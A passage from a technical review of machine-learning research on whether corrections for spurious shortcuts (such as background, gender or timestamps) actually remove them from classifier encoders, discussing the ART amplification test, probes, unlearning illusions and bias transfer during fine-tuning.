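Recent work on images has also found corrected models that still encode the artifact. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examined a correction for vision-language models that replaces the dimensions most closely tied to a person's race, gender or age. Linear probes for these attributes lost less than 1% of their accuracy, and replacing 100 of the 512 dimensions had little more effect. *BiasFlow* (2026) notes more generally that an encoder with high worst-group accuracy can still encode the artifact. But a probe is a separate classifier, so it can't show whether the model's own head responds to what the encoder has kept.

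*Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) proposed a method, ART, that tests the head's response by strengthening the artifact's trace in the final representation and passing the result to the original head. ART requires audit images labelled with both class and artifact, and it has three steps.

The first step finds a direction for the artifact within each class c. For an image with representation h, ART subtracts the class mean μ_c and removes part of whatever points along the direction that separates the classes:

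h̃ = (I − ρP)(h − μ_c)

P projects onto the differences between the class means and the overall mean, and ρ sets how much of that component to remove. Lu and Ji use ρ = 0.5, which removes half. The artifact direction u_c is the difference between the average h̃ with the artifact and the average h̃ without it, scaled to length 1.

Next, a gate discards unreliable directions. It measures how far apart the two artifact groups lie along u_c:

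T_c = |m₁ − m₂| / √((v₁ + v₂)/2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two groups' positions along u_c, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of those positions. ART uses the direction only if T_c exceeds 0.5 and each group has at least 20 audit images. Otherwise it makes no change for that class.

The last step restores the artifact in test images that played no part in choosing the direction:

h′ = h + β · u_c u_cᵀ(h − μ_c)

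With the default β = 2, an image's deviation from its class mean along u_c triples. If the head is linear with weights w, its score changes by β(w·u_c) times that deviation. The score stays the same if w is perpendicular to u_c, but a small leftover weight along u_c has three times its usual effect. ART therefore tests for the kind of failure a frozen model might have if a new camera printed a much bolder timestamp.

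Amplification does not affect all images equally. In the training set of Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, 95% of the land birds appear on land. If the audit images have the same proportions, the class mean lies close to the representations of land birds on land, so amplification hardly moves them. The average land bird on water is then 2.9 times as far from them as before. Few real images are likely to produce such a representation.

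### Nine models before and after amplification

Lu and Ji tested models on three two-class datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the artifact is gender. Only 138 of its 16,287 training images show blond men. In SpuCoDogs, small dogs usually appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. All nine models were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the results are averages over five training runs.

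The first model was trained normally on the biased data, and the second was trained on balanced groups. Three others used existing corrections: last-layer retraining, group DRO, and Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to some training examples. The remaining four used methods adapted from machine unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget part of its training. Lu and Ji changed the target of these methods to make the artifact harder to predict from the representation within each class while preserving task accuracy. They mark the adapted versions with the prefix "A-".

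Probe accuracy was almost the same for the corrected models as for the uncorrected one. Within classes, a linear probe predicted the Waterbirds background with 85.0% accuracy from the uncorrected encoder and 84.6% on average from the corrected ones. The corresponding figures were 77.6% and 77.4% on CelebA, and 95.1% and 95.2% on SpuCoDogs. This is inevitable for last-layer retraining, because the encoder doesn't change. It is more surprising for the four adapted unlearning methods, whose training objective was to reduce this kind of predictability.

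Amplification did separate the models. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after amplification, in per cent, with the change in shortcut errors in brackets, in percentage points. Shortcut errors are the share of images with an artifact atypical for their class, such as land birds on water, that a model assigns to the class usually found with that artifact.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
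|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8 → 4.5 (+35.9) | 36.7 → 13.9 (+17.2) | 33.4 → 2.0 (+32.0) |
| Balanced training | 50.3 → 47.3 (−7.0) | 80.6 → 77.9 (+9.8) | 77.4 → 75.2 (−10.0) |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.3 → 72.1 (+38.2) | 81.7 → 57.2 (+15.6) | 86.0 → 74.6 (+15.6) |
| Group DRO | 64.0 → 55.3 (+17.6) | 82.6 → 58.9 (+12.3) | 85.6 → 74.8 (−4.3) |
| Just Train Twice | 30.3 → 23.2 (+18.0) | 78.5 → 51.7 (+18.4) | 83.0 → 71.6 (+11.3) |
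| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9 → 10.7 (+37.0) | 81.8 → 46.1 (+19.0) | 70.6 → 34.4 (+34.4) |
| A-SCRUB | 28.3 → 8.4 (+38.4) | 57.2 → 24.4 (+19.8) | 55.8 → 10.0 (+44.4) |
| A-SalUn | 20.6 → 7.8 (+39.4) | 82.8 → 53.9 (+17.7) | 68.0 → 23.6 (+40.3) |
| A-SSD | 36.8 → 16.7 (+42.6) | 81.1 → 33.3 (+21.4) | 64.6 → 43.6 (+20.5) |

After amplification, balanced training lost at most 3 points of worst-group accuracy on any dataset. The adapted unlearning methods lost between 12.8 and 47.8 points, and their shortcut errors rose sharply. On CelebA, A-SalUn had the best worst-group accuracy of all nine models before amplification and then lost 28.9 points, so the usual metric did not predict the drop.

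The drops are not comparable between models that start from very different levels. The uncorrected Waterbirds model lost only 7.3 points because it started at just 11.8%, but its shortcut errors rose from 53.2% to 89.1%. The 11.8% baseline is also weak compared with the 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues' standard network.

Last-layer retraining is the hardest case to judge. Lu and Ji describe it and group DRO as closer to decoupled in several settings, meaning that the head no longer responds much to the artifact. Yet amplification raised its shortcut errors on Waterbirds by 38.2 points, more than it raised the uncorrected model's. The published figures are also inconsistent. With two classes, every misclassified land bird on water counts as a shortcut error, so the shortcut error rate cannot exceed 100% minus the worst-group accuracy. After amplification, a worst-group accuracy of 72.1% allows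 at most 27.9% shortcut errors, but the reported numbers add up to 55.4%. The figures also exceed this limit for last-layer retraining and Just Train Twice on SpuCoDogs, and narrowly for balanced training on CelebA. Last-layer retraining's figures are consistent on CelebA, where it lost 24.5 points, slightly more than the uncorrected model.

### What the amplified direction contains

To check whether any disturbance of the representation would cause similar drops, Lu and Ji repeated the procedure with random directions and with directions fitted to shuffled artifact labels. Worst-group accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points on average, compared with 16.5 on Waterbirds, 32.2 on CelebA and 28.3 on SpuCoDogs for ART. These ART averages match the table only if they leave out Just Train Twice. The random directions are a weaker control than they appear because, in 2,048 dimensions, a random direction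 typically captures about 2% of the length of an image's deviation from its class mean, so amplifying along it barely moves the representation. A direction for an unrelated feature that separates images equally well would have been a stricter comparison.

ART also uses each test image's true label to select its direction. A real change in the artifact would not depend on the label, since a new camera prints the same timestamp whatever the diagnosis. When Lu and Ji used the predicted label instead, the average drops fell to 13.2, 25.5 and 18.5 points. With a single artifact direction for all classes, they were 11.5, 20.5 and 15.0. The drop also depends on the strength of the amplification. At β = 0.25, which strengthens the component by a quarter, the average drop on CelebA was only 4.2 points.

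A more serious doubt is that the effect depends heavily on ρ. On CelebA, the average drop was 38.7 points when ART kept the whole component along the label direction (ρ = 0) and 1.9 points when it removed all of it (ρ = 1). Nearly all of the effect therefore comes through the part of the gender direction that also separates blond from non-blond hair. Biased training may have merged the gender and hair directions, so that removing the label component also removes a real shortcut. But a classifier that looks only at hair could produce the same pattern.

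Suppose the representation consists of a hair score and a gender score, and the head calls a person blond if the hair score is above zero. Blond women average (1.5, 1) and blond men (0.9, −1), because the men's hair is a little darker. Most blond people in the data are women, so we can use the women's average as the class mean. The label direction is the hair score. At ρ = 0, ART triples the average blond man's deviation from the class mean, which lowers his hair score from 0.9 to −0.3, and the head misclassifies him. At ρ = 0.5 his score falls to 0.29, and at ρ = 1 it stays at 0.9. ART would indicate a gender shortcut even though the head gives gender no weight. Even a man whose hair score matched the women's average of 1.5 would lose 1.1 points at ρ = 0, because ART moves him along a direction that includes hair colour, by an amount that depends on his gender score.

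Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified a similar problem in experiments that edit a language model's activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) restates their simplest example. A network multiplies its input by (1, 0, 1) to get three numbers, then computes its output as their weighted sum, with weights (0, 2, 1). If the input rises by d, the three numbers change by (d, 0, d) and the output changes by d. If a researcher transfers only the part of this change along (1, 1, 0), the numbers change by (d/2, d/2, 0). The output again changes by d, but only because the edit has activated a dormant pathway through the second number, which no input changes.

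The definition of such an illusion is disputed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) showed that the original definition also counts the third number as an illusion, even though it does carry the signal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions that if adding a direction changes a model's behaviour, the direction can be used to control the model, but the model does not necessarily use it in its own computation. For ART, this means that a large drop after amplification shows that the head is sensitive along u_c, but not whether the artifact alone would produce that movement in a real image.

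In Lu and Ji's ablation, amplifying along the label direction alone reduced performance on CelebA by 24.0 points but raised shortcut errors by only 1.5 points, compared with 17.6 for ART, so ART does more than exaggerate differences in hair colour. But the comparison doesn't rule out the hair-only explanation, because in the label-only version each person's hair score, not their gender, determines the size and direction of the change.

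### Timestamps, a retrained head and a taxonomy

Lu and Ji's timestamp experiment avoids the problem of hair colour. They added date stamps to skin-lesion images from ISIC2019, more often to melanomas than to other lesions, and tested every image with and without a stamp. Since they added the stamps themselves, a difference between the two versions cannot come from the lesion. Balanced training again remained largely stable under ART. Last-layer retraining lost 31.8 points of worst-group accuracy, the largest drop they report for this experiment, and A-SSD lost 17.9. Group DRO and A-NegGrad+ mainly misclassified more stamped non-melanomas as melanoma. The experiment is the study's best evidence that amplification can expose a shortcut that still works after the head has been corrected.

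The researchers then tried to repair the A-NegGrad+ models using ART's directions. They froze the encoders and retrained the heads on both normal and amplified representations. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy after amplification rose from 34.4% to 74.8%, and accuracy on normal images also improved. On Waterbirds, amplification had raised the old head's shortcut errors from 49.6% to 86.5%, but lowered the new head's from 28.5% to 23.3%. On CelebA, the new head was also robust to amplification, but worst-group accuracy on normal images fell from 81.8% to 50.6%. The encoders didn't change, so the trial confirms that ART's result depends on the head as well as the encoding. It doesn't establish wider robustness, because the new heads were trained on the same kind of edit used to test them.

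Lu and Ji use the two measurements to define four categories. They count an artifact as readable if a within-class probe exceeds 70% accuracy, and as restorable if ART lowers worst-group accuracy by more than 15 points. An artifact that is neither has probably been deleted from the representation. If it is readable but not restorable, it is "functionally decoupled" from the head. If it is both, it is a restorable shortcut. If it is restorable but not readable, the probe seems to have missed it. In most of their corrected models, the artifact is readable.

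The thresholds are meant as a rough guide, and they would mislabel the uncorrected Waterbirds model. Its probe accuracy of 85.0% and drop of 7.3 points would classify it as decoupled, although it gets most of its worst group wrong because of the background. The taxonomy makes sense only for models that already perform well on every group, and it should take the rise in shortcut errors into account.

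### The missing comparison with a model that never learned the shortcut

A high probe score after a correction may not come from the shortcut. The encoders in Lu and Ji's study were pretrained on ImageNet, so they could probably distinguish land from water before they were used on any bird dataset. The paper gives no probe score for the balanced model, so we can't tell how much of the 85% is left over from the shortcut.

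Class unlearning aims to make a classifier forget an entire class, and the usual test is whether accuracy on that class falls to zero. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One common method, which assigns random labels to the forgotten class, reduced accuracy on that class from 94.0% to zero, but a new linear classifier trained on the frozen representations recognised the class 92.5% of the time. In most cases, changing only the classification head lowered the model's accuracy on forgotten classes about as much as changing the whole network.

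They also trained a network from scratch without the forgotten class. A linear classifier on its representations still recognised the class 77.4% of the time. On CIFAR-100 it did so 85.2% of the time, higher than the 75.0% for the original network, which had trained on the class. Features a network learns for other purposes can therefore be enough to identify something it never trained on.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, therefore measure a "forgetting gap":

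gap = probe accuracy after unlearning − probe accuracy after retraining without the class

Models that appeared to have forgotten the class still showed gaps of up to 15.4 points across seven datasets. For shortcuts, the equivalent measure would be the corrected model's probe accuracy minus that of a network trained on data in which the artifact does not predict the label.

Restoration tests need the same control. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) identified class-specific features in a vision transformer. They moved the unlearned model's values for these features towards those of the original model, multiplying the difference by ten. Accuracy on the forgotten class returned with most of the 12 methods they tested, and only one method, which resets whole layers, allowed no restoration at any layer tested. But accuracy also returned when the method was retraining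 the pretrained network without the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, that network's accuracy on the class rose from zero to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features from pretraining. Their procedure also adds information from the original model, so a restored prediction may show only that the later layers can still respond to that information.

ART amplifies only what the corrected model's own encoder produces, and its effects on the balanced model are small, as expected of a control. In this respect, its evidence is better than that of the class-restoration study.

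### What later training can change

ART and probes measure a frozen model. Lu and Ji warn that a low ART score applies only to the edit they tested, and that a nonlinear edit or one at another layer might still restore the shortcut. The effects of further training are harder to predict, because it can change the encoding and the head together.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to suppress its output for one feature, B. With the encoder fixed, resetting a single bias to its old value raised the AUROC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed score also increased the output for B, but the AUROC was only 0.159 because the output was larger for inputs without B than for inputs with it. A restoration test therefore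 has to include inputs without the feature, because a larger output alone does not show recovery.

When the encoder could change during suppression, resetting the bias no longer worked (AUROC 0.501), and a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible probes still found traces of B. Samanta and colleagues also took networks whose encoder had stayed fixed, let the encoder change, and trained only the other 15 outputs. This could also weaken the encoding of B, even though the loss did not include B. In such a small network, ordinary training for other purposes can erode a hidden feature that a probe could easily have found before.

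For a shortcut, later training could have the opposite effect if the new data reward the artifact. A frozen model contains only part of the information that determines how fast this happens. ART's result also depends on the weights of the current head, so it doesn't carry over to a new one. To measure how readily the shortcut returns, researchers have to run the later training on both the corrected model and, for comparison, a model that never had the shortcut.

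## Experiments that reuse a corrected encoder for new heads and new tasks

The way to retrain a corrected model with the least compute is to keep its encoder and fit a new head, for either the same task or a different one. If the task is different, it also matters whether the artifact is related to the new label. Most experiments on these two cases date from 2020 to 2022 and used models that are small by 2026 standards.

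### A new head for the same task

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) corrected a classifier, froze its encoder and retrained its head on the original, biased data. The classifier was RoBERTa, a 120-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned to predict people's occupations from short online biographies. The artifact was gender. Only 15% of the software engineers in the training data were women, for example, so a classifier could raise its accuracy by predicting that occupation less often for women.

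To measure use, the researchers calculated each occupation's true-positive gap, which is the share of women in the occupation that the classifier recognised minus the share of men. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation is close to 1 if the classifier favours women most where they are most common, but it doesn't depend on how large the gaps are. The sum of the absolute gaps over all 28 occupations measures their size. It was 2.39 for the uncorrected classifier, an average of 8.5 percentage points per occupation.

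All three corrections changed the training data. Subsampling discards biographies until every occupation has as many women as men. Oversampling reaches the same balance by repeating biographies of the rarer gender. Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". The table gives both figures before and after the researchers retrained the head. It also gives compression for gender, which is higher when a probe can extract gender more easily.

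| Training data | Compression for gender | Correlation of gap with share of women | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 2.39 → 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 2.15 → 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.60 → 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 2.02 → 1.99 |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that subsampling was a mainly cosmetic correction. It cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, which made it look like by far the best correction, but the correlation rose back to 0.70 when they replaced the head. The sum of the gaps also rose, though it stayed below that of the uncorrected model with a retrained head.

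They also trained linear heads on a RoBERTa encoder that had not been fine-tuned on biographies and whose compression for gender was 10.1. The correlation was 0.84 for a head trained on the original data and 0.16 for one trained on subsampled data. Both heads used the same encoder, so the difference came entirely from their training data.

The pretrained encoder had never been part of an occupation classifier, yet a new head trained on it relied on gender at least as much as the uncorrected classifier did. The return to 0.70 in the subsampling experiment shows that a new head can still get gender from the corrected encoder, but it doesn't show that this information is left over from the old shortcut. RoBERTa could already represent gender before it was trained to classify occupations.

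### How well compression predicted the outcome

Orgad and colleagues argue that measuring compression can reveal a superficial correction before anyone retrains the head. Their main evidence is that the scrubbed model had the lowest compression and also changed least when they retrained its head. But scrubbing had lowered the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.70, so there was little for a new head to restore. Retraining the head raised the correlation by 0.01 in both the scrubbed and the uncorrected model, so a correction that did nothing would appear equally stable.

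Anyone who reuses the encoder cares about the new head's final bias rather than how much that bias changed. By the correlation measure, the scrubbed and subsampled models ended nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.70, although compression was twice as high for the subsampled model. The sizes of the gaps fit the argument better. After retraining, the scrubbed model had the smallest sum of true-positive gaps, and its false-positive gaps totaled 0.059, compared with 0.073 for the uncorrected model and 0.081 for the subsampled one. Low compression went with smaller gaps, but the remaining gaps followed the share of women as closely as before.

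Scrubbing also left more gender information than one might expect from its compression score. A probe still identified gender from the scrubbed model's representations with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% on unscrubbed data. Orgad and colleagues traced this to differences in how people write about men and women. Even among nurses, words such as "midwife" indicated a woman and "emergency" a man.

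Across all the occupation models, compression explained 5% of the variation in the correlation measure before retraining and 30% after. The share rose from 5% to 45% for the sum of true-positive gaps, but fell from 35% to 5% for the sum of false-positive gaps. With DeBERTa, another language model, compression explained at most 25% of the variation in any measure after retraining. The data points come from repeated runs of only four training strategies, so a few differences between strategies largely determine these percentages.

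The researchers repeated the experiment on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. A biased model links "she" to a nurse more readily than to an engineer. The uncorrected model's accuracy (F1 score) was 6.6 points higher on sentences that fit such stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. Adding copies of the training sentences with male words replaced by female ones cut this gap to 2.3 points. After the researchers retrained the head on the original data, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the uncorrected model. When they also removed names from the training data, the gap was 2.4 points before retraining and 2.9 after, so about three quarters of the improvement remained.

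Compression did much better on this task, explaining 82% of the variation in the F1 difference before retraining and 71% after. Removing names without adding the altered copies slightly increased compression, from 1.98 to 2.07, and that model ended with the largest difference, 7.4 points. The two best models had similar compression scores, 1.50 and 1.54, but differed in how much bias returned.

The coreference result also shows that a correction made through the training data can change an encoder enough to protect a new head.

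### Fine-tuning the whole encoder on the same task

Developers who reuse an encoder often train all its layers along with the new head. This could erode a correction, or reverse it if the new data are biased. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested how much of a correction survives this training. They corrected a RoBERTa classifier on one dataset, replaced its head, and fine-tuned the whole model on new data with no further correction.

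Their main example is hate-speech detection. Classifiers for this task often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim", because the names of some groups are common in hateful posts. To correct this, Jin and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + α · Σ φ(w, x)²

Here φ(w, x) is the change in the prediction when word w is removed from text x, the sum covers the group names in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from using the group names in its predictions but does not require the encoder to stop representing them.

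In the simplest test, they split a collection of posts from the social network Gab into two halves, one for the correction and one for the later fine-tuning. They then measured false positives on 77,000 sentences generated from templates. For each group, they took the difference between the false-positive rate on sentences that mention it and the overall rate, and added up the absolute differences. This template gap was 17.67 without a correction to the first model and 10.02 with one. Applying the penalty directly while training on the second half reduced the gap to 4.82. The earlier correction therefore produced about 60% of the reduction that the direct penalty did.

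On real posts, much less of the benefit remained. The gap in false positives between posts that mention a group and all posts fell only from 37.4 to 34.3 points, while direct correction reduced it to 18.7. Jin and colleagues also tested occupation prediction on the same biographies that Orgad and colleagues used, with an adversarial correction that trains the encoder to hide gender. The mean gap between men and women was 12.6 points after an uncorrected first stage, 12.0 after a corrected one and 9.6 with direct correction. In a collection of tweets, where classifiers wrongly flag African American English, correcting the first stage made no clear difference.

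The effect was weaker when the later posts came from another site. After a correction on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and fine-tuning on Gab, the template gap was 12.2, compared with 14.0 without the correction. With the sites swapped, it was 6.9 compared with 8.3. Both differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Correcting for two artifacts at once could be worse than not correcting. When Jin and colleagues corrected the first model for both group names and dialect, one version had a template gap of 21.3 on Gab, compared with 12.4 for the equivalent uncorrected model.

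Jin and colleagues tracked φ and its gradient during the later fine-tuning to see why a correction might last. Both started and stayed smaller in the corrected model. A small gradient means changes to the encoder's weights have little effect on how much the group names matter, at least at first. This resembles the slow relearning of a faintly encoded artifact. But the researchers didn't probe the encoders, so it is unclear whether the correction weakened the encoding or only the later layers' response to it.

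Jin and colleagues compared freezing a corrected encoder with continuing to train it, and freezing preserved the correction better in only one of three cases. Freezing the encoder corrected on Stormfront lowered the template gap on Gab from 12.2 to 7.8, although the model also became worse at detecting hate speech. For the encoder corrected on Gab and reused on Stormfront, freezing increased the false-positive gap on real posts from 18 to 25 points. On tweets, freezing reduced the share of African American English posts that the classifier accepted as harmless from 81% to 65%.

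Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder is less expressive and therefore more prone to simple, spurious correlations. Similarly, in the theory for a two-input classifier, a frozen encoder that represents the valid features of the new data poorly leaves more error for the artifact to reduce.

### Different tasks whose data contain the same correlation

Jin and colleagues also transferred an encoder from occupation prediction to coreference resolution, where gender is again an artifact. A model fine-tuned only for coreference scored 8.0 points higher on sentences that fit stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. Training it on biographies first raised this gap to 10.5 points, or to 9.3 with an adversarial correction during that first stage. The correction therefore removed about half of the bias that the biographies had added, though results varied between runs by more than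 this reduction.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, studied corrections made to an encoder before it has a specific task. They estimated the directions that represent gender in RoBERTa's word embeddings and subtracted γ times each embedding's component along them, where γ = 1 is the standard correction. They then fine-tuned the whole model to predict occupations from biographies without pronouns.

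The correction reduced the gender associations in the pretrained model but hardly affected the occupation classifier. Whatever the value of γ, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even with γ = 50, the pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with that of the uncorrected model.

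The bias also did not depend on pretraining. When Steed and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's weights with random ones and trained on the same biographies, the pattern of bias correlated at 0.93 with the pretrained model's. This is close to the comparison needed to judge residual encoding, because the random network had no earlier gender associations to build on and still acquired almost the same ones. In a regression across all their models, a 10% higher share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5% higher ratio of women's to men's true-positive rates. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as the correction did for nurses changed the ratio by only 0.5%.

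Steed and colleagues also found that rebalancing the biographies had little effect, which seems to contradict Orgad and colleagues. Pronouns may explain the difference. Orgad and colleagues left them in the subsampled data, so balancing the genders could make the classifier rely on them less. Steed and colleagues' biographies already had no pronouns, and the remaining clues to gender are also clues to occupation.

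These results suggest that correcting the encoder helps little when the new data contain the old correlation and every layer can adapt to it. Jin and colleagues' more favourable findings conflict with these results less than they appear to. Steed and colleagues subtracted a direction from a general-purpose model, whereas Jin and colleagues retrained the encoder on a labelled task that penalised the artifact. In both studies, only a small effect of the correction survived on the biographies.

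### Different tasks whose data lack the artifact

New data that contain no examples of the artifact can't teach a model either to use it or to ignore it. Steed and colleagues found evidence of this when they removed every comment that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data for a toxic-comment classifier. A network with random initial weights then lost its old pattern of bias against those terms (correlation 0.09). The pretrained RoBERTa kept it (0.93) and classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The associations learned in pretraining mattered here because nothing in the fine-tuning data replaced them.

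*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect with a linear classifier. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of an input, so the weights can change only in directions that occur in the data. If an artifact's direction is perpendicular to all the new inputs, its weight stays at its initial value. *LEVI* (2024) restates a similar result by Xue and colleagues and adds that a fine-tuned model can combine a shortcut from pretraining with another from the new data.

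This protects a corrected linear classifier that keeps its old weights, because a weight of zero on the artifact also stays at zero. A new head doesn't have that protection. Suppose a timestamp shifts the two-number representation of a lesion by (0.5, 1), and the corrected head has weights (1, −0.5). The two effects cancel, so the timestamp doesn't change the score. Someone then trains a biopsy head, with weights starting at zero, on photographs without timestamps, in which the second number is always 0. The second weight stays at zero, and the new head might end up with weights (1, 0). A timestamp would then raise its score by 0.5. The earlier finding that relearning requires a correlation in the new data depends on the assumption that the timestamp affects only its own coordinate.

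Salman and colleagues tested whether image classifiers inherit a shortcut from the network they are built on. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset. They then fitted a new last layer for each of several other tasks, using images without squares. When they added the square to test images, the new classifiers made more mistakes than classifiers built on a network trained on clean images. Fine-tuning the whole network weakened the effect in ResNet-18 but did not remove it. Most other architectures they tried were more robust after full fine-tuning. The number of squares in the original training data did not predict how much of the effect carried over.

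The researchers then added squares at random across all classes of the new task, so that the square no longer predicted the class. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning but did not fully remove it with a frozen encoder, even though a new linear head trained on balanced data should in principle learn to ignore the square. One possible reason is that the square shifts the representation along directions that the head also needs for the task, so the head can't ignore the square without losing useful information.

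Ordinary artifacts also carried over to new tasks. Networks pretrained on the standard ImageNet associate a chain pattern with the class "chain-link fence". Salman and colleagues adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, which has no fence class, and laid a chain pattern over the test images. The network's predictions shifted heavily towards certain classes, whether the encoder was frozen or the whole network was fine-tuned. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not show this shift, so the sensitivity must have come from pretraining.

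They found the same persistence when the task did not change. They trained networks to tell old faces from young ones, on data in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. After further training on women only, half of them old and half young, the networks still tended to classify men as old. Further training on both genders, balanced by age, also left them more sensitive to gender than networks trained on balanced data from the start.

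None of these source models had been corrected, so the experiments show that a shortcut can be inherited, but not that it can return after a correction. This limitation doesn't matter for last-layer retraining, because discarding the head also discards the correction. The experiments provide little evidence about corrections that change the encoder. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) also found that fine-tuned image classifiers can inherit bias, but that suitable fine-tuning data can overwrite it.

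### Flaws in encoders trained without task labels

Many encoders now come from unsupervised training, which uses images, or images paired with captions, instead of task labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024) examined what classifiers inherit from such encoders. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and captions, reached 88.6% accuracy on chest X-rays, averaged over the two classes. On the subset of images from a collection hosted on GitHub, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it.

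Kauffmann and colleagues traced the similarity between pairs of representations back to regions of the images. They found that the encoder represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because both images contained written annotations. The classifier's training data could also have caused the errors. All the COVID-19 images in that training set came from the GitHub collection, while 94% of the others came from a different source. Anything that distinguished the two sources, including annotations, therefore predicted the label well in the new data too.

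Their experiment with trucks is more informative because it includes a correction to the encoder. They used CLIP, a general-purpose encoder trained on images and captions from the internet, to classify eight kinds of truck. CLIP relied partly on a text logo that appeared on photographs of garbage trucks. When the researchers inserted the logo into every test image, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the features in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. A classifier built on this pruned encoder scored 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% with the logo. Removing these features protected a new head without reducing accuracy, but this was for one artifact that was largely irrelevant to the task. Removing them would presumably reduce accuracy on a task that involved reading signs.

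Two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered versions of the same image, were unaffected by the logo. But in photographs of fish, they responded to the people holding the fish rather than to the fish. On a rebalanced set of images that all contained people, accuracy at identifying fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. A conventionally trained network lost only two points. Information about people may be useful for another task, so it is hard to decide in advance what a general-purpose encoder should discard.

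Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that developers should correct the encoder itself, since otherwise they have to repeat the correction for every new task. The truck experiment supports this conclusion for a known artifact that nobody needs. But Steed and colleagues' results suggest that later training can recreate the shortcut if the new data contain the correlation.

### Whether extractability predicts which feature a model adopts

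Residual encoding would be a useful warning if it predicted what a model learns from new data. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested such a prediction on models that had not undergone a correction. They gave each model two features to choose from. The target feature always determined the label, while the artifact usually occurred together with it. For each feature they estimated the minimum description length (MDL) of its labels, and then calculated

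relative extractability = MDL(artifact) / MDL(target)

A high value means that the target is comparatively easy to learn. They predicted that models with a high value would need fewer counterexamples, which are training examples where the artifact occurs without the target.

In a synthetic task, a small network had to classify sequences of ten numbers, and the artifact was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network ignored the artifact once 0.1% of the training sequences were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to detect than the artifact (relative extractability of 0.001), the network kept relying on the artifact even when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

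Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models to recognise grammatical sentences. In one of the 20 datasets, the target was subject-verb agreement and the artifact was a word such as "often" at the start of the sentence. For each model and dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that gave nearly perfect performance. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5, and at least moderately negative for the others. Relative extractability usually predicted this share better than the extractability of either feature alone. Probing only for the artifact therefore omits half of the relevant comparison, since a correction can also work by making the valid features easier to extract.

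*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference when models learn from rewards instead of labelled examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) derives predictions from the description length of the features, their reliability and the amount of training data, and these predictions matched how networks behaved on new distributions in several partly synthetic datasets.

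The implications for residual encoding are less clear. Lovering and colleagues calculated description length while training all the model's weights, so their measure reflects how quickly the whole network learns to detect a feature. A probe on a frozen encoder measures something narrower. They also note that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to adopt a feature. Showing this would require changing extractability before fine-tuning.

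Mendelson and Belinkov's corrected language models had higher compression for word overlap than the uncorrected one, which suggests that word overlap was easier to extract from them. Lovering and colleagues found that models need more counterexamples to avoid a shortcut when it is easier to extract relative to the valid features. If this also holds after a correction, and the corrections did not make the valid features easier to extract to the same degree, the corrected models should need more counterexamples during later fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues' hate-speech results point in the opposite direction, since their corrected encoders usually relied less on the artifact after further training, but the study did not measure how extractable the artifact was.

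## Experiments that measure how fast a removed shortcut is relearned

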